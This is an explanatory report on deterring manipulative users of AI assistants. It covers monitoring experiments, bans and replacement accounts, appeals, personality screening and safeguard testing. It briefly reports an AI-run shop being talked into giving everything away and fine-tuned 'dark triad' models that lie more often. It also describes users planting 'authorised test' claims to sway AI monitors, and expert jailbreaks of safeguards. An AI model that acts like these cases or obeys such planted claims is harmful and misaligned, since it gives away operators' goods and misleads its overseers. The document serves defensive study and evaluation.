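Limits outside the model reduce what a liar can gain. Monitoring and sanctions add a penalty for trying, and they can cover claims that can't be checked against records, such as whether a vase arrived broken. How well they work against manipulative users depends partly on how those users behave when they know a machine is monitoring them.

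### A coin task with an AI monitor

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *从显性威慑到隐性内化* ("From overt deterrence to covert internalization"), tested this with 46 students, 38 of them women. In each of 120 rounds, a student guessed how a virtual coin would land, saw the result and reported whether the guess was right. The program made half of the guesses wrong. Students earned 10 coins for reporting that they were right and 1 for reporting that they were wrong, and their pay depended on their total.

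In a random half of the rounds, a picture of an AI appeared in the corner of the screen. The students knew this meant an AI assistant was checking their report. Anyone who lied in one of these rounds immediately lost 50 coins. There was no penalty for lying in the other rounds.

After the task, the students filled in the Short Dark Triad questionnaire. Wang and colleagues split them at the median on each trait.

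| Group | Students | Honest reports, no monitor | Honest reports, visible monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Machiavellianism | 26 | 79% | 98% |
| Low Machiavellianism | 20 | 95% | 99% |
| High psychopathy | 29 | 82% | 99% |
| Low psychopathy | 17 | 94% | 99% |
| Everyone | 46 | 85% | 98% |

The percentages cover all the students' reports, including those about right guesses, where lying would have lost them money. If students lied only about wrong guesses, those high in Machiavellianism misreported 42% of their wrong guesses without the monitor and 4% with it.

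Wang and colleagues' results suggest that monitoring stopped nearly everyone from lying, and that people high in Machiavellianism or psychopathy had been lying more. Lies fell from 21% of reports to 2% among students high in Machiavellianism, and from 5% to 1% among the others. The paper concludes that visible monitoring is especially effective on high scorers. Its tests support a larger rise in honesty in that group (p = 0.011 for Machiavellianism and 0.039 for psychopathy), but low scorers had little room to improve. In a further analysis that used exact trait scores instead of two groups, neither trait reliably changed the added effect of making the monitor visible (p above 0.5).

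Even that conclusion rests on a small sample. The researchers calculated that 39 people would be enough to detect the overall effect of monitoring, but comparing groups within the sample requires many more people. The 16-point gap in unmonitored honesty between high and low scorers on Machiavellianism is compatible with a true gap of about 5 to 27 points. Splitting the students at the median also puts someone who scored just above it in the same group as the top scorers.

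The students answered the questionnaire after the task according to the method section, but before it according to the English abstract. If they answered it afterwards, those who had just lied for money may have been more willing to call themselves manipulative. The experiment also had no human monitor, so it cannot show whether an AI deters people more or less than a person would.

### When the monitor is hidden

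The same students then repeated the task without the picture. They knew the AI might check some rounds, but not which ones. They gave honest reports 94% of the time, compared with 98% under the visible monitor and 85% with no monitor. Wang and colleagues infer that monitoring works best when people can see it.

An operator who can check only some of what users do may do better to hide when they are being monitored. In the visible version, a picture showed students whether there was a monitor, so they also knew when nobody was watching. Averaged over monitored and unmonitored rounds, honesty was about 92% in the visible version, slightly lower than the 94% in the hidden version. In the combined analysis, students were much less honest when they could see that there was no monitor than when they could not tell, and the difference was larger for those high in Machiavellianism.

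By inference, an operator who checks every conversation should say so, while one who checks a sample should announce the checks but not reveal which conversations they cover. The evidence for this is weak because the hidden version always came second, after all the students had practised and some had lost coins for lying. Practice could also explain their faster answers in the hidden version (0.49 seconds, compared with 0.64 under the visible monitor), which Wang and colleagues attribute to uncertainty.

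### Rewards and moral messages

Wang and colleagues also tested gentler methods on new groups of students. In one experiment, 60 students did the coin task with no monitor and no penalty. In the middle third of the rounds, they received 50 extra coins whenever they gave five honest reports in a row. The researchers did not announce the bonus or tell the students when it ended.

Honesty rose from 89% to 97% while the bonus was available, then fell to 93% after it ended. The bonus was worth more than lying. Students guessed wrong two or three times in five rounds on average, and lying about those guesses would have gained them about 23 coins. Students who had noticed the pattern therefore earned more by being honest. Some may have stayed honest afterwards because they had not realised the bonus was gone, rather than because honesty had become a habit.

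After the bonus ended, students high in Machiavellianism were honest 92% of the time and the others 96% (p = 0.044). Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that Machiavellian people stop being honest when honesty is no longer rewarded. But this was the only statistically significant difference among nine comparisons (three traits at three stages), and one such result could easily be due to chance.

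Another 62 students received moral messages instead of money. The program praised honest reports and responded to lies by asking whether the choice fitted the student's values. The honesty rate barely changed, going from 88% to 89% and back to 88%. Students high in narcissism were less honest than the others throughout.

These messages showed students that the program could recognise each lie, but no consequence followed, and the students still lied about as often as before. This suggests that an assistant will not deter users by telling them it has noticed a false story unless there is also a consequence, though that is an inference from one experiment.

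The paper's statistics for this experiment contain errors. For example, it reports no significant change in honesty between stages (p = 0.319), but the test statistic beside that figure would give a p-value far below 0.001. That test statistic is identical to the one for the bonus experiment, so it is probably a copying mistake. Average honesty was almost the same in each stage.

Social disapproval can reduce lying in other settings. *The influence of social reward and punishment on deception* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that social rewards and punishments made people deceive less, and that punishments worked better. Concern for reputation explained part of the effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that praise or blame from an anonymous AI matters little to people because it doesn't express a real person's opinion. This explanation fits the evidence that people feel less judged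 by chatbots, but the two studies used different tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the AI.

### Do threats deter people high in psychopathy?

Wang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the coin-flip study by Jones and Paulhus, in which psychopathy still correlated with cheating after a warning. But that study did not show that people high in psychopathy ignore threats, and the two experiments used very different threats.

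Jones and Paulhus only announced random checks, without saying how likely one was, and any penalty would come later. In the Chinese experiment, the picture meant that a lie in that round would certainly cost 50 coins, and the loss appeared at once. A worker who valued a clean record at $2 and thought the chance of a check was 5% would expect to lose 10 cents on average by lying, which is less than the 25-cent bonus. The same worker would have no reason to lie if every lie were caught.

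Almost nobody lied under the visible monitor, so there was little variation in lying for psychopathy to predict. The two sets of results are therefore compatible with the idea that people high in psychopathy are more willing than others to cheat but are deterred when a penalty is certain and immediate.

Manipulative users may still be slower to learn from penalties. *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which different psychopathic traits went with different problems in learning from reward and punishment. Users have much less to learn when a visible monitor makes the penalty clear before they lie than when a ban arrives three weeks after the misuse. No experiment has varied the delay and certainty of a penalty while measuring both traits, so this is still an inference.

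### When a lie stops paying

The coin task shows how much detection a sanction needs. Let *G* be the gain from a lie that succeeds, *L* the loss from one that fails, and *q* the chance of detection. A lie pays on average when (1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, so it stops paying once:

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

A successful lie earned a student 9 extra coins (10 instead of 1), and a detected lie cost about 50. Lying therefore loses money on average when the chance of detection is above 9/59, or about 15%. If students who were caught kept the 10 coins for the false report, the threshold would be 9/50, or 18%.

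If the hidden monitor checked half of the rounds, as the visible one did, its checking rate was well above either figure, and each lie would have cost the student about 20 coins on average. Students still lied in about 6% of rounds. Nobody had told them how often the AI checked, so they may have underestimated the risk or lied a few times to find out.

Losing an account is a weaker deterrent when the account costs almost nothing to replace. Suppose a user can gain €20 from misusing an assistant. The table shows how likely detection must be to make the attempt unprofitable, ignoring effort and guilt. In the middle column, the operator stops the attempt and the user gains nothing. In the last column, the operator finds the misuse afterwards and the user keeps the €20.

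| What losing the account costs the user | Detection needed if the attempt is stopped | Detection needed if the user keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| €200 | 9% | 10% |
| €50 | 29% | 40% |
| €20 | 50% | 100% |
| €2 | 91% | No rate is high enough |
| Nothing | 100% | No rate is high enough |

A ban that comes too late doesn't deter someone using a throwaway account, however good the detection is. The operator then has to block the attempt itself or make accounts harder to replace.

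Harsher penalties lower the detection rate an operator needs, but they also fall on people the monitor wrongly accuses. A warning does less harm to a curious user who repeats a refused request, but anyone who can open new accounts can try again with each one and risk only another warning. An operator could limit this by restricting new accounts to low-risk functions, so that users must build up an account they would not want to lose before they can gain much by lying.

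### Bans and replacement accounts

Developers ban a large and growing number of accounts. The figures below come from the transparency pages of Anthropic (2025), Anthropic (2026) and Anthropic (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
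| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans increased almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse did not necessarily increase as much, because the company may have gained users or become better at finding violations. Anthropic does not break bans down by reason, and it also bans people for breaking its rules on supported regions. One person with 50 throwaway accounts can also account for 50 bans.

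Many violators also get what they want before they are banned. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), an estimated 5 to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whose use broke its rules, for services it provided before limiting or ending their access. The company warned investors that users could return through replacement accounts, and said it had expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September. Enforcement also costs a developer revenue, which gives it a reason to act slowly.

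OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports "recidivism" by an influence operation of likely Russian origin, which came back and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such groups may use several AI models at different points in an operation. In that case, a ban by one company takes away only one of their tools.

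Some of the banned users deceived people for a living, though nobody measured their personalities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia, using both manually written requests to ChatGPT and an automated chatbot. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that other accounts belonged to people posing as law firms and US officials.

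Companies can make a ban harder to recover from by sharing what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp started an investigation of a Cambodian scam network. OpenAI later passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. If several services act on the same evidence, the network has to replace its accounts on all of them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency linked attackers' lower costs to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets other software use a model, and a reseller gives customers access through accounts the reseller controls.

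When the developer bans such an account, the reseller loses it, but the customer can move to another and may lose almost nothing (the bottom row of the table above). Reselling also mixes many people's requests in one account, which may make it harder for a monitor to connect one person's attempts. People can also run open models on their own computers, where there is no operator to ban them.

Identity checks could make replacement accounts harder to open, since most people have only one legal identity. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to start requiring photo ID and selfies in July 2026 for personal accounts when it suspected abuse or an underage user. According to the same page, the change did not cover corporate or API users, which would leave open the route that API resellers use. Users could also get around the check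 with stolen or borrowed documents, though these are harder to get than a new email address.

### Reviewers and appeals staff as targets

A user who cannot get past an automated safeguard may try to deceive the people who review its decisions. Someone banned for fraud can tell an appeals reviewer that a thief took over the account, that the messages were research, or that a disabled relative depends on the service. Reviewers have to take such stories seriously because some are true. The evidence that people low in Honesty-Humility lie more readily when nobody can check should apply to appeals as much as to chats, although no study described here tested appeals.

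According to Anthropic's figures, the proportion of successful appeals roughly tripled between late 2025 and early 2026. Rapid expansion may have produced more wrongful bans, reviewers may have become more generous, or more violators may have persuaded reviewers to reinstate them. Any of these would raise the success rate, so it is hard for outsiders to judge an appeals process from such figures.

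Suppose 1,000 banned users appeal, and 100 of the bans were mistakes. Reviewers accept 80% of appeals from innocent users and 30% of appeals from violators. They restore 80 innocent users and 270 violators, so 77% of the restored users are violators. If violators can appeal up to three times, with an independent 30% chance each time, about 590 of them get back in.

Now suppose reviewers must find support in the account's own records before restoring it, and this cuts their acceptance of false stories to 3%. If they still accept 80% of true ones, they restore 80 innocent users and 27 violators. Login records can support a claim that the account was stolen, and the conversations often show what the user was doing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts in an influence operation that had asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports about the operation. Such requests are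 better evidence than anything the user writes in an appeal.

Other protections follow from the same reasoning:

- A second reviewer should reach a decision before seeing the first one's opinion, so that one convincing story has to work twice.
- Appeals should require new evidence after the first refusal.
- Staff should handle them in writing and without giving their names, which removes the opportunity to build rapport or threaten someone personally.
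- The operator should recheck a random sample of restored accounts some weeks later.

The case for handling appeals in writing is tentative, because the evidence that manipulative people are less persuasive in text comes from one research group. Written appeals also disadvantage honest users who write badly, so a phone call may still be appropriate when the records leave real doubt.

AI reviewers need similar protection. A user can write messages partly to influence a monitor that will read the conversation later, for example by stating that a harmful request is an authorised test. The monitor should treat such statements as claims to check. The forged documents at the AI-run shop caused the same problem, except that here it affects the reviewer.

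### What a personality screen would catch

If some people are more willing to cheat than others, an operator might want to identify them in advance and watch them more closely. A favourable test of this idea uses the strongest correlation Jones and Paulhus found in their first coin-flip study, which was 0.23 between psychopathy and cheating. In that study, 13% of participants cheated.

For a trait and a yes-or-no outcome, the gap between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, is:

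*d* = *r* / √(*P*(1 − *P*)(1 − *r*²))

where *P* is the share of people who cheat. With *r* = 0.23 and *P* = 0.13, *d* is about 0.7. The average cheater therefore scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on psychopathy than the average honest participant. That looks like a useful difference, but the two groups still overlap a great deal.

Suppose scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the operator flags the top tenth. Among 1,000 people like those in the study, 130 would cheat. The screen would flag 100 people, about 31 of whom would be cheaters and 69 would not, and it would miss about 99 cheaters.

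Serious abuse of an assistant is probably much rarer than cheating for a 25-cent bonus. If one user in 1,000 is an abuser and the gap in scores is the same, the results for a million users look like this:

| Who the screen flags | Users flagged | Abusers among them | Share of flags that are right | Abusers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 100,000 | About 280 | 0.3% | About 720 |
| Top 1% | 10,000 | About 50 | 0.5% | About 950 |

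A better questionnaire would not solve this. The example has only 1,000 abusers, so a test that flagged 100,000 people would be wrong about 99,000 of them even if it caught every abuser. Flagging fewer people helps only if the test separates abusers from other users far better than any measure of the dark traits does.

Behaviour can separate abusers from other users much better than personality can. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are abusers, and that half of the abusers and one in 1,000 other users send a request that a classifier flags as attempted fraud. The classifier would flag about 1,500 people, a third of them abusers. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a rare action is better evidence of abuse than a common trait.

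Wang and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. In their combined analysis of the first two experiments, monitoring and traits explained 19% of the variation in honesty. Allowing for each student's general level of honesty raised this to 66%. The students' records of reports showed consistent differences between them that the questionnaire mostly did not capture.

### Faked answers and traits inferred from chats

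The correlation of 0.23 also comes from people who had no reason to fake their answers, whereas users would have a reason if their answers determined how closely an operator watched them. *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* (Dolan, 2026) describes a simulated job application in which some people concealed their antisocial traits, while those high in narcissism emphasised their narcissism.

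Faking would remove what little value the screen has. If half of the abusers in the example answered like average users, the screen would flag about 190 of the 1,000 abusers instead of 280. If all of them did, it would flag about 100, the same as picking users at random. People with callous personalities who answered honestly would still be flagged.

An operator could try to infer traits from conversations instead. Wang and colleagues propose something similar, in which an AI would estimate users' personalities from signals such as decision speed, attitudes to risk and responses to past incentives, then adjust how it monitors them. But in their first two experiments, response times did not differ reliably between students with high and low Machiavellianism or psychopathy. They found differences only for narcissism, and the pattern changed between experiments.

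Inferring personality from chats also adds errors. Suppose a score based on chats correlates at 0.4 with the questionnaire and has no other connection with abuse. The gap between abusers and others would shrink from 0.7 standard deviations to about 0.3, and if the operator flagged the top-scoring tenth of users, only about 0.16% of them would be abusers. The system might wrongly score a novelist who writes cruel characters, or someone asking how to deal with a manipulative partner, as callous. If a chat contains an attempt at fraud, the operator can respond to the attempt without guessing at the user's personality.

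### Privacy, law and the case for using trait signals

People tell assistants about their health, families and mistakes to get help. An operator that scored their character from those conversations would be using what they shared against them. Users who knew about the scoring might hold back information the assistant needs, and manipulative users would have a reason to write more carefully.

A trait score is also hard to contest. Someone accused of sending a fraudulent request can show that a thief used the account, but someone labeled callous has no comparable evidence to offer. Errors would also fall more heavily on men, who tend to score higher on the dark traits. If men's average were 0.4 standard deviations above women's, a single cutoff for the top tenth would flag about twice as many men as women in a population with equal numbers of each.

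The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts this kind of profiling. It limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, which might include losing an account they need for work. A score that suggests a mental disorder could also count as health data, which has stronger protection.

The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The rule mainly concerns policing, so it may not apply to a company screening its own customers, but it makes the same distinction between what someone has done and what they are like.

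The strongest case for trait signals is for a limited use, in which an operator consults them only to decide which suspicious accounts a person reviews first, with no effect on access. In the screening example, abusers are about 2.8 times as likely as other users to score in the top tenth. If an account's behaviour already suggests a 20% chance of abuse, a score in the top tenth would raise that to about 41%, and a lower score would reduce it to about 17%. Reviewers with limited time could then find serious cases sooner.

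That calculation holds only if the score adds information beyond the user's behaviour. Using a score inferred from the same suspicious messages would count the same evidence twice. The calculation also depends on honest answers, which the people the operator wants to find are the least likely to give.

Wang and colleagues want to match the type of monitoring to the person, for example by using frequent small rewards and penalties for people high in psychopathy. Their own results suggest that an operator would gain little from this. The visible monitor produced 98 or 99% honest reports in every group in the table, so knowing a student's personality score would not have changed the choice of safeguard.

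## Testing whether a safeguard holds

The refund example assumed that a record check approves 1% of false claims. An operator has to measure that rate on its own system. Ordinary traffic gives a poor estimate because manipulative users pick the requests most likely to work.

### A test procedure

A test starts with the outcome to prevent, such as a customer getting a refund without a matching record. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), advises developers to also name the people they want to stop and write down their assumptions. A requirement such as "the assistant should resist manipulation" is too vague, because two reviewers could read the same chat and disagree about whether the assistant had failed. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends that researchers put clear product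 safety specifications ahead of abstract ethical principles.

The operator then decides what the imagined user knows, can spend and stands to gain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a case of large-scale harm in which the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The testers get at least the same resources, including other AI models and money to buy methods from black markets. Contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and none should own shares in the developer, because shareholders gain when a model passes. For a shop, the imagined user might be a customer with a free afternoon, three email addresses and $40 to gain.

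Real attackers may work much harder than any tester, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving testers extra advantages. It also recommends keeping testers separate from the people who built the safeguard, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

Testers must be free to adapt their attacks. In Clymer and colleagues' design, they can send any message, make the requests in any order and combine parts of several replies. If the real requests would be dangerous to hand out, the developer can substitute harmless ones, but has to show that the safeguards block both kinds equally well. The team building the safeguards should not see the requests beforehand, because it could then prepare for the test instead of for real attackers.

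The operator should count attempts as well as prompts. An attempt is everything a user does with one story before giving up on it, which might take 30 prompts. Time matters too. Clymer and colleagues plot how many requests each tester gets answered against the hours spent. Bans would cut the search short, so in this main test they instead tell testers when a ban would have happened and add the time needed to replace the account to the tester's hours. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

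Those hours feed into an estimate of risk. Suppose a harmful project needs *r* answers, an unprotected assistant supplies *Q* a day, and getting past the safeguards takes *E* extra days. The chance of success then satisfies:

*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E* days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

A user who needs 300 answers and gets 10 a day would finish in 30 days. If safeguards add 60 days, the user needs 90, and the risk falls if few people would persist that long. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and they warn that the approach is hard to justify where a few requests can do serious harm. A customer manipulating a shop's AI needs only one success to get a refund, so the shop should care more about the chance that its safeguard fails even once.

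The same test should include honest users. The operator can give some participants a true claim and record how often the assistant refuses them and how long they have to argue. The operator should also ask them how the conversation went. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of an AI service agent for an airline or a shop. An automatic check compared the final state of the company's database with the expected one. Participants rated 71% of the conversations that failed this check as successes, and a third of those that passed as failures or only partial successes.

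Finally, the operator repeats the test after every change of model, and preferably after changes to the assistant's instructions or tools. AISI found that the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. An old result can therefore be badly out of date, and the next change might weaken a safeguard. Clymer and colleagues propose continuing to test while the assistant is in use and correcting dangerous weaknesses within a month. In one of their simulations, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, but that delay depends on the simulation's settings.

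### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of getting past a safeguard, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Even a safeguard that fails only 1% of the time has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

Even these figures are optimistic if users learn. Users can often tell from a refusal which rule applies or which part of their story led to it, and they can also learn from methods others have published. The last column below assumes that a user's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every ten attempts.

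| Attempts | Chance of a success, no learning | Chance of a success, with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99% |

The formula can also be too pessimistic. If an assistant rejects every version of a particular story, repeating it a hundred times achieves nothing. But a persistent user will probably try a different one.

Limits on accounts help because they keep *k* small. A user who gets five attempts per account has a 5% chance of succeeding with the first account, and needs 20 accounts to make 100 attempts. If each replacement takes two hours to set up, the 19 replacements take 38 hours of work for a $40 refund. As with the refund cap, this works only if accounts are hard to replace. Users can also carry what they have learned from one account to the next.

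### What zero failures can show

If a safeguard has no failures in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This limit is the rate *p* at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equals 5%.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Chance of a success in 20 attempts at that rate | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
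| 30 | 10% | 86% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

The same rule applies to honest users. If the assistant wrongly refuses none of 300 honest customers in a test, it might still wrongly refuse 1% of all honest customers, or 10,000 in a million.

Trials are rarely independent, because testers reuse their own ideas. Suppose ten testers make 30 attempts each, and results from the same tester have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 attempts then provide about as much information as 44 independent ones (300 divided by 1 + 29 × 0.2). Even if none of them breaks the safeguard, the true failure rate could still be about 7%.

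### Who should do the testing

| Testers | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paid experts | Finding the weakest point | Few people, with more skill than most users |
| Open bounty | Finding a wide range of methods | The operator can't control how hard people try |
| Ordinary users with money at stake | Estimating how often typical dishonest users succeed | They may miss attacks that need skill |
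| Participants with measured traits | Finding out whether personality predicts attempts or success | Needs hundreds of people |
| Simulated users | Repeating thousands of conversations cheaply | They have nothing to gain or lose |

Expert testers nearly always find a way past a safeguard. AISI's team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so expert testing is more useful for measuring how long a safeguard lasts than whether it can be broken. Bounties attract more testers but can still miss attacks, as the one for Anthropic's classifiers did. AISI also ran an exercise with the security company Gray Swan that identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That total shows how much a large search can find, but an operator would need the number of attempts to calculate a failure rate.

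It is worth having ordinary people test a safeguard even when experts are available. Journalists persuaded the AI running the shop to give everything away, and an operator who had tested only for technical attacks might have missed that weakness.

### Simulated users

Simulated users are language models that play the customer. Zhou and colleagues gave 31 of them the same 165 tasks as their human participants, with the same service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated users.

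The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They offered more information at the start than people did and pushed back less when something went wrong. About half of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers told one model to behave in ways they had observed in people, some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

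*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers also exposed different failures than people did, and they matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well.

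Both studies used customers with legitimate requests, and Zhou and colleagues' participants were themselves playing a role. The problem could be worse for manipulative users, though this is an inference. A simulated customer that gives up politely after a refusal will make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

### Giving a model dark traits

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B behave more like people high in the dark traits. They steered the model by changing its internal activity while it wrote. They used a tool that separates this activity into many features, and amplified three related to manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences.

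The model then answered the Short Dark Triad and 12 questions about everyday situations, with higher scores for darker choices. It also played a game in which it could send another player a false message about which option paid better.

| Condition | Short Dark Triad (1–5) | Everyday situations (1–5) | Messages in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.56 | 1.38 | – |
| Three features amplified | 3.31 | 2.15 | Unchanged |
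| Told to be deeply Machiavellian | 4.66 | 4.83 | Unchanged |

Steering made the model more exploitative. For example, its willingness to report a colleague's mistake for personal advantage rose from 2 to 4. But it was still just as unwilling to hide a car's defect from a buyer. Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception depend on separate processes in the model, and that safety training may have protected honesty in particular.

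Another explanation is that the game did not measure strategic deception. When the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still sent the same message. When they let it explain itself, it said one outcome was better for itself even when both gave it the same payoff. Telling it to be Machiavellian transformed its other answers but made no difference in the game.

The reported effect on everyday situations (*d* = 10.62) also cannot be compared with effects in people, because it is the change divided by the spread between five runs of one model, and those runs barely varied.

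Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, got a different result with fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of examples). They trained seven models to give the most extreme answers to questionnaires about the dark traits. Models trained on all three traits told an average of 1.44 lies in three opportunities, compared with 1.03 for the original models. The two studies used different methods and mostly different models, and it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

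Lulla and colleagues also gave 318 people personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks, and 277 had complete data. They conclude that the trained models mirror human antisocial behaviour. The evidence is weak for deception. Lying in the game helped predict people's narcissism, but it was not selected as a predictor of Machiavellianism or psychopathy in the analysis. Even for narcissism, the analysis predicted new people's scores less accurately than guessing the average for everyone.

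The training didn't separate the traits cleanly either, since the models scored highest on Machiavellianism whichever trait the researchers trained. The models also became worse at following instructions and more prone to very short answers, which would make them poor at arguing with an assistant.

A model's questionnaire score can also change with the situation. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, gave seven models about 1,000 scenarios for each dark trait. Most models chose fewer dark answers when told the test was part of a job application at a psychological treatment centre. When told to appear ruthless for a leadership job, most models scored more than 70 percentage points higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently.

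A high score therefore shows that a model can describe itself as manipulative, not that it will attack a safeguard as a manipulative person would. Simulated manipulative users are still useful for producing many different false stories and for repeating old attacks each time the model changes. Any attack that gets through reveals a real weakness, however unrealistic the attacker, but if none does, that is only weak evidence that the safeguard would hold against people. Simulated users have no account or money to lose, so these tests cannot show whether a sanction deters anyone.

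### The missing experiment

Researchers can learn directly how people high in these traits attack a safeguard by measuring participants' traits and watching them try. For example, an assistant could hold a bonus code, worth €5 in the study and useless elsewhere, that it may give only to participants who have completed an extra task.

Participants would fill in Machiavellianism, psychopathy and Honesty-Humility questionnaires at least two weeks earlier, so that their behaviour in the experiment could not affect their answers. The researchers would then assign them at random to one of three safeguards:

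- The assistant decides whether to believe the participant, who can try as often as they like.
- The assistant decides, but a detected false claim brings a warning, and a second one costs the participant €2.
- Software releases the code only if a record shows that the participant has done the extra task.

The experiment needs two rounds to separate willingness from skill. In the first, the researchers would ask people not to request the code unless they had earned it, much as Jones and Paulhus asked people to flip a coin only once. They would record who tried anyway, what false claims they made and whether they continued after a warning. In the second, the researchers would allow everyone to trick the assistant and pay those who succeeded. If high scorers tried more often in the first round but succeeded no more often per attempt in the second, they would be more willing to manipulate but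 no better at it.

A study needs 173 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21, about the average in this field, according to a meta-analysis that Jones and Paulhus cite. That would be enough to show that a trait matters under one safeguard, but not that it matters less under another. If the correlation is 0.21 under the first safeguard and zero under the second, detecting the difference takes about 350 people in each group.

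| Part of the sample | People |
|---|---|
| Three groups of 350 who have not earned the code | 1,050 |
| 100 people per safeguard who have earned it, to measure wrongful refusals | 300 |
| Total needed | 1,350 |
| Total to recruit, if 19% fail attention checks or take part twice | About 1,670 |

The 19% comes from Jones and Paulhus's second study, which excluded 104 of 545 people. More people would drop out between the questionnaire and the experiment.

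This sample would still be too small to detect smaller differences. If a safeguard only halved the correlation, each group would need about 1,350 people. Psychopathy and Machiavellianism are also hard to separate because they overlap. If psychopathy correlated with attempts at 0.21 and Machiavellianism at 0.11, telling them apart would require about 640 people under the same safeguard.

Few volunteers would score very high on psychopathy, so the researchers could screen a larger pool and invite more high scorers. Even then, an experiment with a €5 prize could not show what people would do for €5,000.

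### Signs of a misleading test

Some designs make a safeguard look better than it is:

- **A fixed list of prompts.** Developers can train an assistant to handle the list, and a list cannot change its approach after a refusal. The 192 messages that Henestrosa and colleagues used are helpful for comparing how models reply to accounts of manipulation, but they don't show how long a safeguard would hold against someone who kept trying.
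- **Single messages.** A user may spend several messages building a believable story before asking for anything forbidden.
- **No incentive.** Testers who earn the same whether they succeed or fail have little reason to continue after the first few refusals.
- **No measure of wrongful refusals.** An assistant that refuses every request would pass with a perfect score.
- **A success rate without the number of attempts.** Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. For example, the same safeguard could have a rate of 1% if each attempt counts separately and 63% if one success in 100 attempts counts as a failure.
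- **Only simulated attackers.** The result may depend on which model played the user.
- **A different system.** A test of last month's model, or of the assistant without its payment tools, may not apply to the one customers are using.
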